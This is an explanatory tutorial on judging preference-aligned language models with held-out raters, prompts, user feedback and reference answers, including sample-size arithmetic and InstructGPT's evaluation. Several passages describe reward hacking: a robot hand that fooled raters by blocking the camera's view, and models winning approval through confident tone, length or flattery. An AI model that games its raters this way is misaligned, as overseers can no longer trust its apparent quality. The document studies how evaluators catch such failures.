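# Judging preference alignment with held-out human feedback and reference answers

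## What preference alignment is and what can be held out

Preference alignment trains a language model on human judgments of which of several answers is better. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. At that stage it does not reliably answer questions, and may instead follow a question with the kind of text that surrounds such questions on the internet. Preference alignment is one of the later steps that turn the model into an assistant. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

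In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places preference alignment among three kinds of training that a model can receive after it has learned to predict text. Instruction tuning shows the model examples of requests with good answers. Preference alignment works on style, tone and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. Many current models have gone through all three, so comparing the finished model with the raw text predictor would credit preference alignment with gains from the other two. The fair comparison is with the starting model, meaning the model immediately before preference alignment.

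### How the training works

The developer first takes a set of prompts (whatever people type in), has the starting model write two or more answers to each, and asks raters which answer is better. Raters are people asked or paid to judge answers, unlike users, who wanted the answers. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one or score answers consistently out of ten.

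Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual way to connect scores with human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

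Reinforcement learning then trains the language model. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. They may then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the cycle.

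A shorter route exists. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method works on the compared pairs directly, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The score of an answer becomes

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

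where β is a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. This score goes into the same Bradley–Terry formula as before. For somebody who has to judge the outcome, the choice of route therefore changes little: either way, the target of the training is the set of choices that the raters made.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change its predictions. Rafailov and colleagues state this property as a lemma. A developer can therefore learn from comparisons which answer the raters liked better, but not whether either answer was any good. The model also learns from pairs in which the "chosen" answer is wrong. Lambert notes that such pairs are common and that in some of them both answers are wrong.

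### Three things that "it worked" can mean

A developer who reports that preference alignment worked may be making any of these claims:

1. The model fits the people who supplied the training labels. Shown new answers, these raters would prefer the trained model's to the starting model's.
2. Other people prefer it too.
3. Its answers are in fact better: more often correct, more useful, or closer to what its designers intended.

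The algorithm directly aims to fit the training raters' preferences, which reflect more than their personal taste. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that its raters' preferences also depended on the instructions they received, on the setting (a paid job) and on who gave the instructions. A model that fits these labels therefore fits only the judgments of one group of people doing a specific task under specific instructions.

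The claim that other people prefer the model is incomplete unless it specifies which people. They could be another batch of contractors from the same agency, a product's customers, practising doctors or a country's adult population, and approval from one of these groups is weak evidence that the others would approve.

The claim that the answers are better needs a standard other than approval. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has none. For the poem, being better means little more than being better liked, so the opinions of a wide enough range of readers can nearly settle which answer is better. On the factual question, a majority of readers can be wrong. Most requests to an assistant fall between these two. Medical advice, for example, can be factually right or wrong, and its explanation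 can be clear or muddled. Where the standard is the designers' intention, the evaluator also needs that intention in writing. Ouyang and colleagues used "helpful, honest, and harmless", whose parts can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous.

A model can satisfy its raters and still fail at the task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts a case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgments of people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object. This looked like a grasp on the screen, so the raters approved, although the hand was not holding anything.

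Casper and colleagues explain that training can exploit any gap between what people approve of and what is actually desirable, because the reward model learns from human approval. In text, the equivalent of the camera angle is anything the rater cannot see or has no time to check, such as whether a cited court case exists.

### What can be held out

Holding something out means keeping it out of training to test with later. In preference alignment, an evaluator can hold out different things, and the choice determines which claim the test can support.

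| Held out | What the evaluator does | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Gives the model prompts absent from training; the training raters judge the answers | The model fits its training raters |
| Users | Takes prompts from people who contributed nothing to training | The model fits its training raters on a wider range of requests; if the new users judge for themselves, other people prefer it too |
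| Raters | Brings in judges who supplied no training labels | Other people prefer it too, so far as they resemble the new judges |
| Kind of feedback | Judges by evidence of a sort that training never used, such as a check against a verified answer | The answers are in fact better, so far as the new evidence tracks that |

In ordinary machine learning, holding out examples (the first row) is usually enough. A developer who trains a program to recognise cats sets some photographs aside, and the label "cat" is, near enough, the correct answer. If the program does well on these unseen photographs, it has learned something about cats rather than memorised a list. In preference alignment, the label is a rater's choice. New prompts still reveal memorisation, since a model that had only stored the winning answers from training would do badly on them. But the raters bring the same habits to the new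 prompts, so a model that has learned those habits scores better on the test.

Suppose, for example, that the score a rater gives an answer is the sum of its real quality and its surface appeal, meaning anything that wins approval without improving the answer, such as length or a confident tone. Training raises the appeal of a model's answers by two points and lowers their quality by one. Raters see a net gain of one point, and by the Bradley–Terry formula they prefer the trained model's answer about 73% of the time. They would prefer it equally often if quality had risen by one point and appeal had not changed. Ten times as many prompts would only make the 73% estimate more precise, because averaging over many prompts tends to cancel raters' careless slips but not their shared liking for confident prose. This is why Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fine-Tuning Language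 Models from Human Preferences* that evaluating a model with the raters who trained it is "perilous".

The more the test prompts differ from the training prompts, the broader the fit that a good score demonstrates. When a single collection is split at random, many test prompts closely resemble training prompts. A stricter test uses topics absent from the training data, as *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) did with a second set of questions. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) held out prompts both from the field where the human labels came from and from a new field, so that the difference between the two scores would measure how much worse the model does in an unfamiliar field. Designs like these test whether a learned preference carries over to new material. They don't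 test whether the preference was worth learning, since a robot hand that fooled its raters with one object could fool them with many others.

Holding out users is a better way to hold out prompts, because one customer's requests resemble each other in subject and phrasing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split their data by user rather than by prompt. Holding out users is more useful when those users also judge the answers. They know what they wanted, while other raters have to guess it from the prompt. They also know whether the answer served its purpose, at least when the result shows quickly.

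Using new raters keeps the old raters' quirks out of the evaluation. If the training team liked bulleted lists and the public does not, a new panel drawn from the public will reveal the difference. But the panel cannot correct for a weakness it shares with the team. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters. The robot hand is an extreme example, since any number of new viewers watching the same screen would also have approved. How much the new raters differ from the old ones, and whether they work under the same instructions, therefore matters more than whether they are new.

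The last thing that can be held out is the kind of feedback. For the robot hand, a second camera or a sensor recording whether the object had left the table would have exposed the failure at once. If a text model learned from quick comparisons, an evaluator can run the code it wrote, compare its factual answers with verified ones, or give a specialist an afternoon and a library to check its work. Such evidence is valuable because its errors differ from those of the training labels, but a new kind of feedback does not guarantee this. For example, flattery can earn both a thumbs-up from a user and a favorable judgment in a paid comparison, although these are different kinds of feedback.

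An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to rate or compare answers in place of a person, mainly because human judgment is expensive to obtain at scale (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three formats: scoring a single answer, choosing between two, and grading an answer against a reference answer. Whether a judge's verdicts count as a new kind of feedback depends on the information it receives. A judge that predicts which answer people would like is a substitute for raters and can have the same blind spots. In one of their tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave each judge the question, the model's answer and the verified answer, and asked only whether the model's answer was correct. The verified answer is information that a rater comparing two answers often lacks.

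Held-out material must stay out of training. Developers may train in rounds, and comparisons they collected to check one version can end up in the training data for the next. Ziegler and colleagues did this deliberately with their progress checks. This is a sensible use of expensive labels, but the final test then needs material that was not used in any round.

Three measures apply these ideas. Held-out ratings are new human judgments of the model's answers, usually compared with another model's, on prompts that were not used in training. Preferably, the raters did not label any of the training data. User satisfaction is how the people who wanted the answers react to them. Developers gauge it from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, side-by-side choices inside a product, or behaviour such as asking the same question again. The third measure compares the model's answer with a reference answer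 that someone designated in advance as correct or exemplary.

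## Running a comparison with held-out prompts and raters

In a preference comparison, two models answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Most of the decisions that determine what a win rate means come before the first judgment.

Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT is a good example to learn from because they documented almost every step. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a text predictor whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors, then applied preference alignment.

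### Fixing the claim and drawing the prompts

The evaluator starts by writing the claim in one sentence that names the two models, the people whose requests they will answer, the people who will judge, and the criteria. For InstructGPT, the claim might be, "On requests from OpenAI customers who contributed no training data, contractors told to put truth and harmlessness first prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's." Writing the claim out also helps the evaluator see its limits. OpenAI's customers at the time had mostly come off a waitlist that began with the company's own employees, so they were not a sample of the public.

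Prompts can come from a product's logs or from people who write them for the test. Logged prompts show what users type and how often. Written prompts can cover rare or dangerous requests that a modest sample of logs would miss, and they avoid exposing users' private data, but they reflect the writer's idea of what users want.

Ouyang and colleagues tested mainly on logged prompts. They removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, kept at most 200 from any one customer, and split the data by user ID. The test set held 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer.

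Cleaning up the prompts matters because votes between nearly identical answers are close to coin tosses and pull every win rate towards 50%. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. They found 205 nearly identical prompts asking how many r's are in "strawberry", and more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting-only cases, although the answers often hardly differed.

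The evaluator can sample from the cleaned pool at random or by category. A random sample supports a claim about the average request, and it is easy to defend if the evaluator records how the computer drew it, as *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) did for the 60 scenarios it took from a set of 500. Sampling by category guarantees enough cases of each kind, but the evaluator must then weight the categories by their real frequency before reporting an overall figure. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) combined the two approaches. It started with 20 pairs of answers and added 30 more to balance genres and model families, choosing the additions without regard to their quality scores.

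Prompts can also favour one of the models being compared. People who used early InstructGPT models had learned to phrase their prompts as instructions, so these prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

### Choosing the baseline

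Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 more often than not.

These figures overstate the benefit of preference alignment, since plain GPT-3 had received no training in following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a passage placed before the user's request to get the model to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best passage, and the team used the one with the higher reward-model score. Against GPT-3 with this prompt, InstructGPT's win rate was 71 ± 4%, 14 points lower than against plain GPT-3.

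Comparing InstructGPT with the model trained only on the contractors' example answers comes closest to isolating the effect of preference alignment. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of the time, a preference margin (δ, the win rate minus one half) of 0.234, compared with 0.35 against plain GPT-3. This baseline still differed from the model that entered preference alignment, because it had gone through the example answers 16 times, while the other had gone through them twice, with some ordinary text mixed in.

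Ouyang and colleagues compared all the other models against this model because its performance was near the middle of the field. A mid-level opponent is a sensible choice when there are many models to compare. If they all beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, the win rates barely separate them.

A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about how it compares with its predecessor or a rival's product. Both are legitimate baselines, but they differ from the new model in so many ways that a win over either doesn't show that preference alignment caused it.

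### Recruiting raters and writing their instructions

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, and their taste is probably closer to the public's than a specialist's is. They are a reasonable choice when any reader can see what makes an answer good, as with a birthday poem. Specialists are worth paying for when quality depends on something a lay reader would miss. *ActReview* (2026), which trained a model to write reviews of scientific papers, used graduate-level raters with peer-review experience. For medical advice, an evaluator could ask doctors whether an answer is correct and patients whether it is clear.

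Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and how well they answered delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those hired went through onboarding and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

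Screening and training make raters more consistent, but they also make the raters' judgments more like those of the researchers, whose opinions determined who passed and how to settle doubtful cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

Written instructions have to specify what raters should do when the criteria conflict. For the final evaluation, raters were to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness on most tasks. They could still favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task.

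Instructions also work better when they cover things a rater can see in the text. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the answer, and asked instead about specifics, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class.

The raters had followed a different rule when labelling the training data, one that put helpfulness to the user first. The final test therefore applied a stricter standard than the one the model had learned from, so a win under it is somewhat better evidence than a win under the old rule would have been. How much better depends on how often the two rules favor different answers. They probably seldom did on harm, since raters flagged things like violent content too rarely in the customer data to show significant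 differences between models. Problems with truthfulness were more common. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

If InstructGPT had done badly, Ouyang and colleagues could not have told whether training had failed or had succeeded at the wrong target, because the raters' instructions changed between training and evaluation. An evaluator with the budget should have raters judge the same answers under both sets of instructions.

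### Hiding the models and shuffling the order

Raters who know which answer comes from the new model may favour it or try too hard not to. The evaluator therefore labels the answers A and B and keeps the key separate until judging ends. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery* also hid automated scores and the other raters' judgments from each rater. Blinding cannot hide an answer's length or style, and both can sway a rater.

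The evaluator should randomize the order of the two answers separately for every pair, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) did, because raters may favor whichever answer they see first. Suppose two models are equally good and raters choose the first answer 55% of the time. If the new model always comes first, it wins 55% of the comparisons, and adding more comparisons doesn't remove the bias. If the order is random, the new model wins 55% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 45% of the rest, which averages to 50%.

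Showing every pair in both orders is an even stricter check. Human raters remember the first showing, so a different person should rate the second order. LLM judges don't have this problem, but they do need the check. In *PresenceBench*, an October 2026 study of how models adapt to a user's state, a GPT judge reversed 16.7% of its choices in an audit of order effects.

### Collecting the judgments

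Raters choosing between two answers pick up small differences and, as in training, don't have to keep their scores consistent. NVIDIA's *Arena*, an in-house voting tool unrelated to the public website, is meant for subjective qualities that no automatic metric captures, such as which of two captions reads better. But these choices don't show whether either answer is good.

A rating scale records how good each answer is. With a 1 to 7 scale, an evaluator can see whether the winning answers deserve a 3 or a 6, and can compare models whose answers were never compared directly. However, one rater may give a 5 to an answer that another would give a 6, and small differences between two answers often disappear because both get the same score.

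Many evaluators collect both scores and preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score each response from 1 to 7, answer a series of yes-or-no questions about it, and then rank all the responses to the prompt. The scores and rankings largely agreed. In the creative-writing study, three raters scored each of 100 texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and a separate study collected preferences on 30 pairs. Separate studies cost more, but they prevent the scores from influencing the preferences.

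A middle way is to have raters grade how strongly they prefer one response over the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that forces a choice by leaving out the tie.

Forcing raters to choose captures slight preferences and keeps the arithmetic simple, but it produces noise when the answers are equally good. Allowing ties lets raters report that they see no difference, and the tie rate is itself informative. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, 2026) reports ties in 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgments about the overall winner. A forced choice would have hidden how often raters saw no difference between the models on trust, ethics and safety. Raters can still vote arbitrarily when ties are allowed, as the votes on greetings in Arena show.

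*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* and Arena both add a fourth option for when both answers are bad. This restores some of the information about absolute quality that a plain comparison loses. If raters choose "both fail" in half the comparisons, a model with a high win rate on the rest still gave bad answers at least half the time.

An evaluator who allows ties must choose how to count them, and the choice can change the headline. Take 100 comparisons with 45 wins for the new model, 25 losses and 30 ties:

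| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate | Preference margin δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as half a win | (45 + 15) / 100 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Left out | 45 / 70 | 64% | 0.14 |
| Kept in the total, but not as wins | 45 / 100 | 45% | −0.05 |

*ActReview* used the first rule, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* used the second and reported the tie rate separately. Counting a tie as half a win is the safer default, because the two models' win rates then add up to 100% and a test with many ties gives a figure near 50%. Leaving ties out shows only which model wins when there is a winner. If 98 of 100 comparisons were ties and the new model won the other two, its win rate under this rule would be 100%.

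The evaluator also has to choose whether raters judge single answers or whole conversations. Single answers take less work to judge, and both models get the same prompt. Conversations reveal faults that a single answer cannot, such as forgetting what the user said earlier or giving way when the user objects. But from the second message on, what the rater types depends on the model's previous answers, so the two models are no longer compared on the same input.

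One solution is to fix the conversation in advance and judge only the last reply. Another, which Lambert describes for collecting training data, is to have the rater choose an answer at every turn and continue from it. This keeps the conversation natural, but the model whose answer was rejected has to continue from the other model's text. Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the replies, since a model can sway that person by agreeing with them. A separate judge is harder to sway this way, but using one makes live conversation impractical.

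The evaluator has to plan early for some overlap between raters, because agreement can only be measured on pairs that more than one person judged. *PresenceBench* gave each pair to one rater and a fifth of the pairs to a second, while *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* had all three of its raters judge all 450 comparisons. In *PresenceBench*, the raters agreed much more about whether an answer was correct (0.959 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which answer won (0.551), which is a reason to ask about correctness separately.

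### Reporting the result

A usable report gives the win rate with its margin of error, the rule for ties, the number of prompts and raters, and the number of judgments per pair. It describes the raters and the baseline, reproduces the instructions in full, and states how many prompts raters skipped. Ouyang and colleagues, like many others, told raters to skip very unclear tasks, but an assistant has to handle those too.

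Rater agreement belongs in the report even when it is low. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, raters agreed only slightly more than chance (κ = 0.142, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper reports this figure and notes that raters can disagree about single prompts and still share an overall preference. It pooled all their judgments instead of forcing a consensus.

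### How much InstructGPT's held-out raters show

Ouyang and colleagues also hired held-out raters, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. The held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% among the training raters.

This is evidence against one worry, that the model had merely learned the quirks of some 40 individuals. A second experiment by Ouyang and colleagues supports this conclusion. They divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the predictions on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group only slightly less accurately (69.6 ± 0.9%) than those of raters they had learned from (72.4 ± 0.4%).

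The held-out raters were only partly independent of the screened team. They had not taken the screening test, so they were not selected for agreement with the researchers, as a second screened team would have been. But they came from the same vendors and labour market, and did the same kind of paid task. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The five-group experiment covers an even narrower population, since all five groups came from the screened team.

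The high agreement among the held-out raters does not help much here, because it only measures whether they agreed with each other, and a shared weakness would raise it too. A more relevant measure is how often a held-out rater and a training rater chose the same answer from the same pair. The gap between 77.3% and 72.6% also does not show that screening was useless. Agreement rises when the pairs are easier, so the two figures are comparable only if both groups judged pairs of similar difficulty.

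Plain GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it often failed to attempt the task, which almost any reader would notice. Even if InstructGPT had gained five points by matching the training raters' quirks, it would still have beaten GPT-3 by a wide margin with the new raters. A harder test would compare closely matched models, where a difference in taste could change the winner.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that other people prefer the model, but only for contractors from these vendors. Ouyang and colleagues called it preliminary and asked for work on broader groups of users. It does not show whether the answers were better in ways the raters couldn't see, and their other evidence on that was mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On DROP, a reading test that compares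 answers with reference answers, the large model's score without worked examples fell from 27.5 to 15.2, a loss that could not be seen in the raters' 85% preference for the model. Most of that loss came before preference alignment, since the model trained only on example answers had already dropped to 15.8.

### Human preference tests in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft AI ran a similar test. According to its *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, professional raters compared its new model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, blind and side by side, on 1,276 tasks that included both single prompts and longer conversations, and they preferred the Microsoft model. Surge, which supplied the raters, adds that they were a mix of generalists and professional experts. Surge sells such evaluations, so its account is partly an advertisement.

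The baseline here is a competitor's product. Customers want that comparison, but it cannot show what preference alignment contributed, because the two models differ in their data, size and every stage of training. A small academic study, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), is a better recent example for that purpose. It had three non-expert raters judge pairs of responses, shown in random order, from a model trained by reinforcement learning and the same model before that training.

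The Microsoft result also shows why a win rate is more informative than a verbal description. Microsoft's launch post says that raters "preferred" MAI-Thinking-1, while another Microsoft page says that users rated it "at parity" with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either description could fit a win rate of 52%, but only "preferred" could fit 65%.

Keeping a test held out has become harder because human judgments now enter development at several points. The technical report on the same model (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes using human evaluation to help choose the mixture of training data, and lists Arena conversations and logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant among the material for training style. Tasks and raters that guided such choices are no longer held out. A model trained on Arena conversations has also learned from the kind of conversation that Arena's visitors vote on, even if every prompt is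 new.

Other companies run the comparison inside their products. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI quietly sent a growing share of its traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1 and ran blind pairwise comparisons on it. The new model won 64.78% of the time against the one then in use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application in which registered users talk to various models about whatever they like and are sometimes asked to choose between two answers. Users who judge answers to their own requests know what they wanted, but the evaluator gives up control over who judges and by what standard, including whether they put truth first, since nobody has told them to.

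Recruitment has also broadened. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, engaged over 20,000 people across 22 demographic groups for HUMAINE, the project behind Petrova's figures on ties. Age divided their preferences more than any other characteristic, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. A young team of contractors like InstructGPT's would have missed these differences, and so would a second team hired the same way.

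Some evaluators have also moved away from instructions like InstructGPT's, which had raters weigh everything in a single choice. *PresenceBench* assessed safety separately and made preference subject to a check on correctness. Separate checks seem wise because a casual comparison is a poor way to find safety problems. In HUMAINE, 65% of judgments on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties.

Several research papers from 2026 reduce the human comparison to a check on an LLM judge. *ActReview* had two people judge each of 200 examples under the same protocol as its automatic judge, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* describes its human test as a supplementary diagnostic. This is much cheaper, but a few hundred human judgments can confirm only the broad direction of a result. *PresenceBench* instead used human raters to decide the ranking and LLM judges only as a cross-check.

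## How many judgments are needed and what rater disagreement means

The number of judgments a comparison requires depends mainly on how close the two models are. Fifty are enough when raters prefer one model three times out of four, but detecting a small improvement can take more than a thousand. An evaluator can estimate the number before hiring raters.

### Deriving the sample size

If two models are equally good, each judgment is a coin toss, and the win rate from n independent judgments scatters around 50% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5/√n. With 100 judgments, that is 5 percentage points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, because equally good models produce a result that extreme only 5% of the time. The new model therefore has to win about 60 of 100 judgments to be significantly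 better.

The evaluator also wants the test to detect a difference that really exists. The probability that it does so is the test's power. If the true win rate were exactly at the threshold, the observed one would fall short of it half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 90% power, the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold, since chance pulls a result down by more than that only 10% of the time. The preference margin δ must therefore be as large as both distances together:

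δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63/δ²

For a true win rate of 60%, δ is 0.10 and the test needs 2.63/0.01 = 263 judgments. For 56%, δ is 0.06 and the number rises to 2.63/0.0036, or about 731. Because δ is squared in the denominator, halving it quadruples the number of judgments needed.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Judgments for 90% power | 95% confidence interval if the test observes that rate |
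|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | ± 3.0 points |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | ± 3.6 points |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | ± 5.9 points |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | ± 8.6 points |
| 75% | 0.25 | 42 | ± 13.1 points |

The last column uses the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed win rate. If an evaluator repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true win rate. The interval shows the range of win rates compatible with the data.

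The formula is a good approximation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own answers, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, close to the 117 in the table.

A test that is too small often misses real differences and exaggerates the ones it finds. Suppose the new model's true win rate is 54% and the evaluator collects 100 judgments. The test will usually find no significant difference. A significant win requires an observed win rate of about 60% or higher, so the reported margin over 50% would be at least two and a half times the true one.

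### How close real comparisons are

In the preprint *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (January 2026) applied the formula to votes from the public Arena website. Lee discarded ties and kept the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 remaining votes. The margin was 0.10 or less in six of these pairs (17.6%).

The preprint states that this group needs 500 judgments or more. That figure comes from the six pairs' median margin of 0.072, which implies 506 judgments, and not from the 0.10 threshold, where the formula gives 263. Half of the pairs therefore need fewer than 506.

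Six pairs out of 34 are also too few to estimate a general rate precisely, and the 95% interval around 17.6% runs from roughly 8% to 34%. Most of the comparisons were easy. The median margin among the 34 pairs was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, for which 26 judgments are enough. The abstract describes most comparisons as having small margins, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Still, a developer comparing a model with its previous version is more likely to face a small margin than someone comparing two arbitrary models from a public site.

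Lee found more close pairs on BigCodeArena, a similar site where people compare programs and can run them before voting: 27 of 66 pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. But Lee accepted pairs with as few as 10 votes, and a win rate based on 10 votes has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Some pairs counted as close may therefore be much further apart, and some of the others may be much closer.

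More recent evidence from Arena also suggests that leaderboards can have too few votes to rank models precisely. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard. The data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model, and with an average of 27 possible ranks for each of the top five.

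According to Lee, an evaluator can save judgments by focusing on the kinds of prompt that best separate two models, but only if a few kinds account for most of the difference between them. In that case, the evaluator can start with a small sample of every kind and use the remaining judgments on those with the largest margins. If the models differ by a similar amount on every kind, no kind is more informative than another. Lee proved that sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency is then the best worst-case strategy, up to a constant factor.

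Lee tried the two-stage method on existing human votes. On Arena, it did not increase power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts for which several people had judged each pair of answers, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, still far too low to be useful. The method also changes what an evaluator can claim. A difference found by concentrating on coding prompts shows that the models differ at coding, but they may not differ on the average request.

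A carefully chosen set of prompts may help more, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. Lee found that this variation was about 1.5 times as large on Arena as on MT-Bench, and samples of equal size separated the models better on MT-Bench. Lee also claims that such sets produce larger margins, but the preprint's median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321).

The formula requires a margin that nobody has measured yet. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a requirement of 731 judgments. But the 95% interval around that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. Only 66 judgments would be needed if the true rate were 70%, while no number would be enough if it were 50%. It is safer to plan for the smallest win rate that would change a decision. If a company would not release a model that wins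 less than 55% of the time, it needs about 1,050 judgments, regardless of the pilot result. The pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how often raters will call a tie.

The tie rate matters because the formula counts only judgments that pick a winner. In Lee's close pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1%. At that rate, 731 decisive judgments require about 930 comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win does not change this total, because it shrinks the margin but also makes the win rate less variable.

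### When a test finds no difference

A result of "no significant difference" means the data are compatible with equality, but they may also be compatible with a large difference. Suppose the new model wins 104 of 200 comparisons, or 52%. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so the new model could be clearly worse than the old one or clearly better. Lee argues that evaluators should describe such results as underpowered and report the smallest margin their test could have detected. For 90% power, that margin is 1.62/√n, where n is the number of judgments, or 11.5 percentage points with 200 judgments.

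To show that two models are about equally good, the evaluator decides before the test what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way. They can then claim equality only if the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. If the models really are equal, about 1,300 judgments give a 90% chance that the 95% interval will fit inside that range.

Microsoft's comparison of MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about this size, with 1,276 tasks. With one independent judgment per task, a win rate of 52% would have had an interval from 49.3% to 54.7%. Microsoft could then have claimed parity to within 5 points, but not that raters preferred its model. With the same win rate on 200 tasks, it could not have made either claim.

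### Judgments that are not independent

Every figure so far assumes that the judgments are independent, meaning that if the evaluator already knows the overall win rate, seeing one vote doesn't help predict the next. Several votes on the same pair of answers break this assumption. If five people judge a pair in which one answer contains an obvious mistake, all five will probably vote for the other answer, so the last four votes add little information.

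Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator collects five votes on each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 500 votes provide as much information as 500/2.2, or about 227, independent votes. An evaluator who calculates the confidence interval using 500 gets one about a third too narrow.

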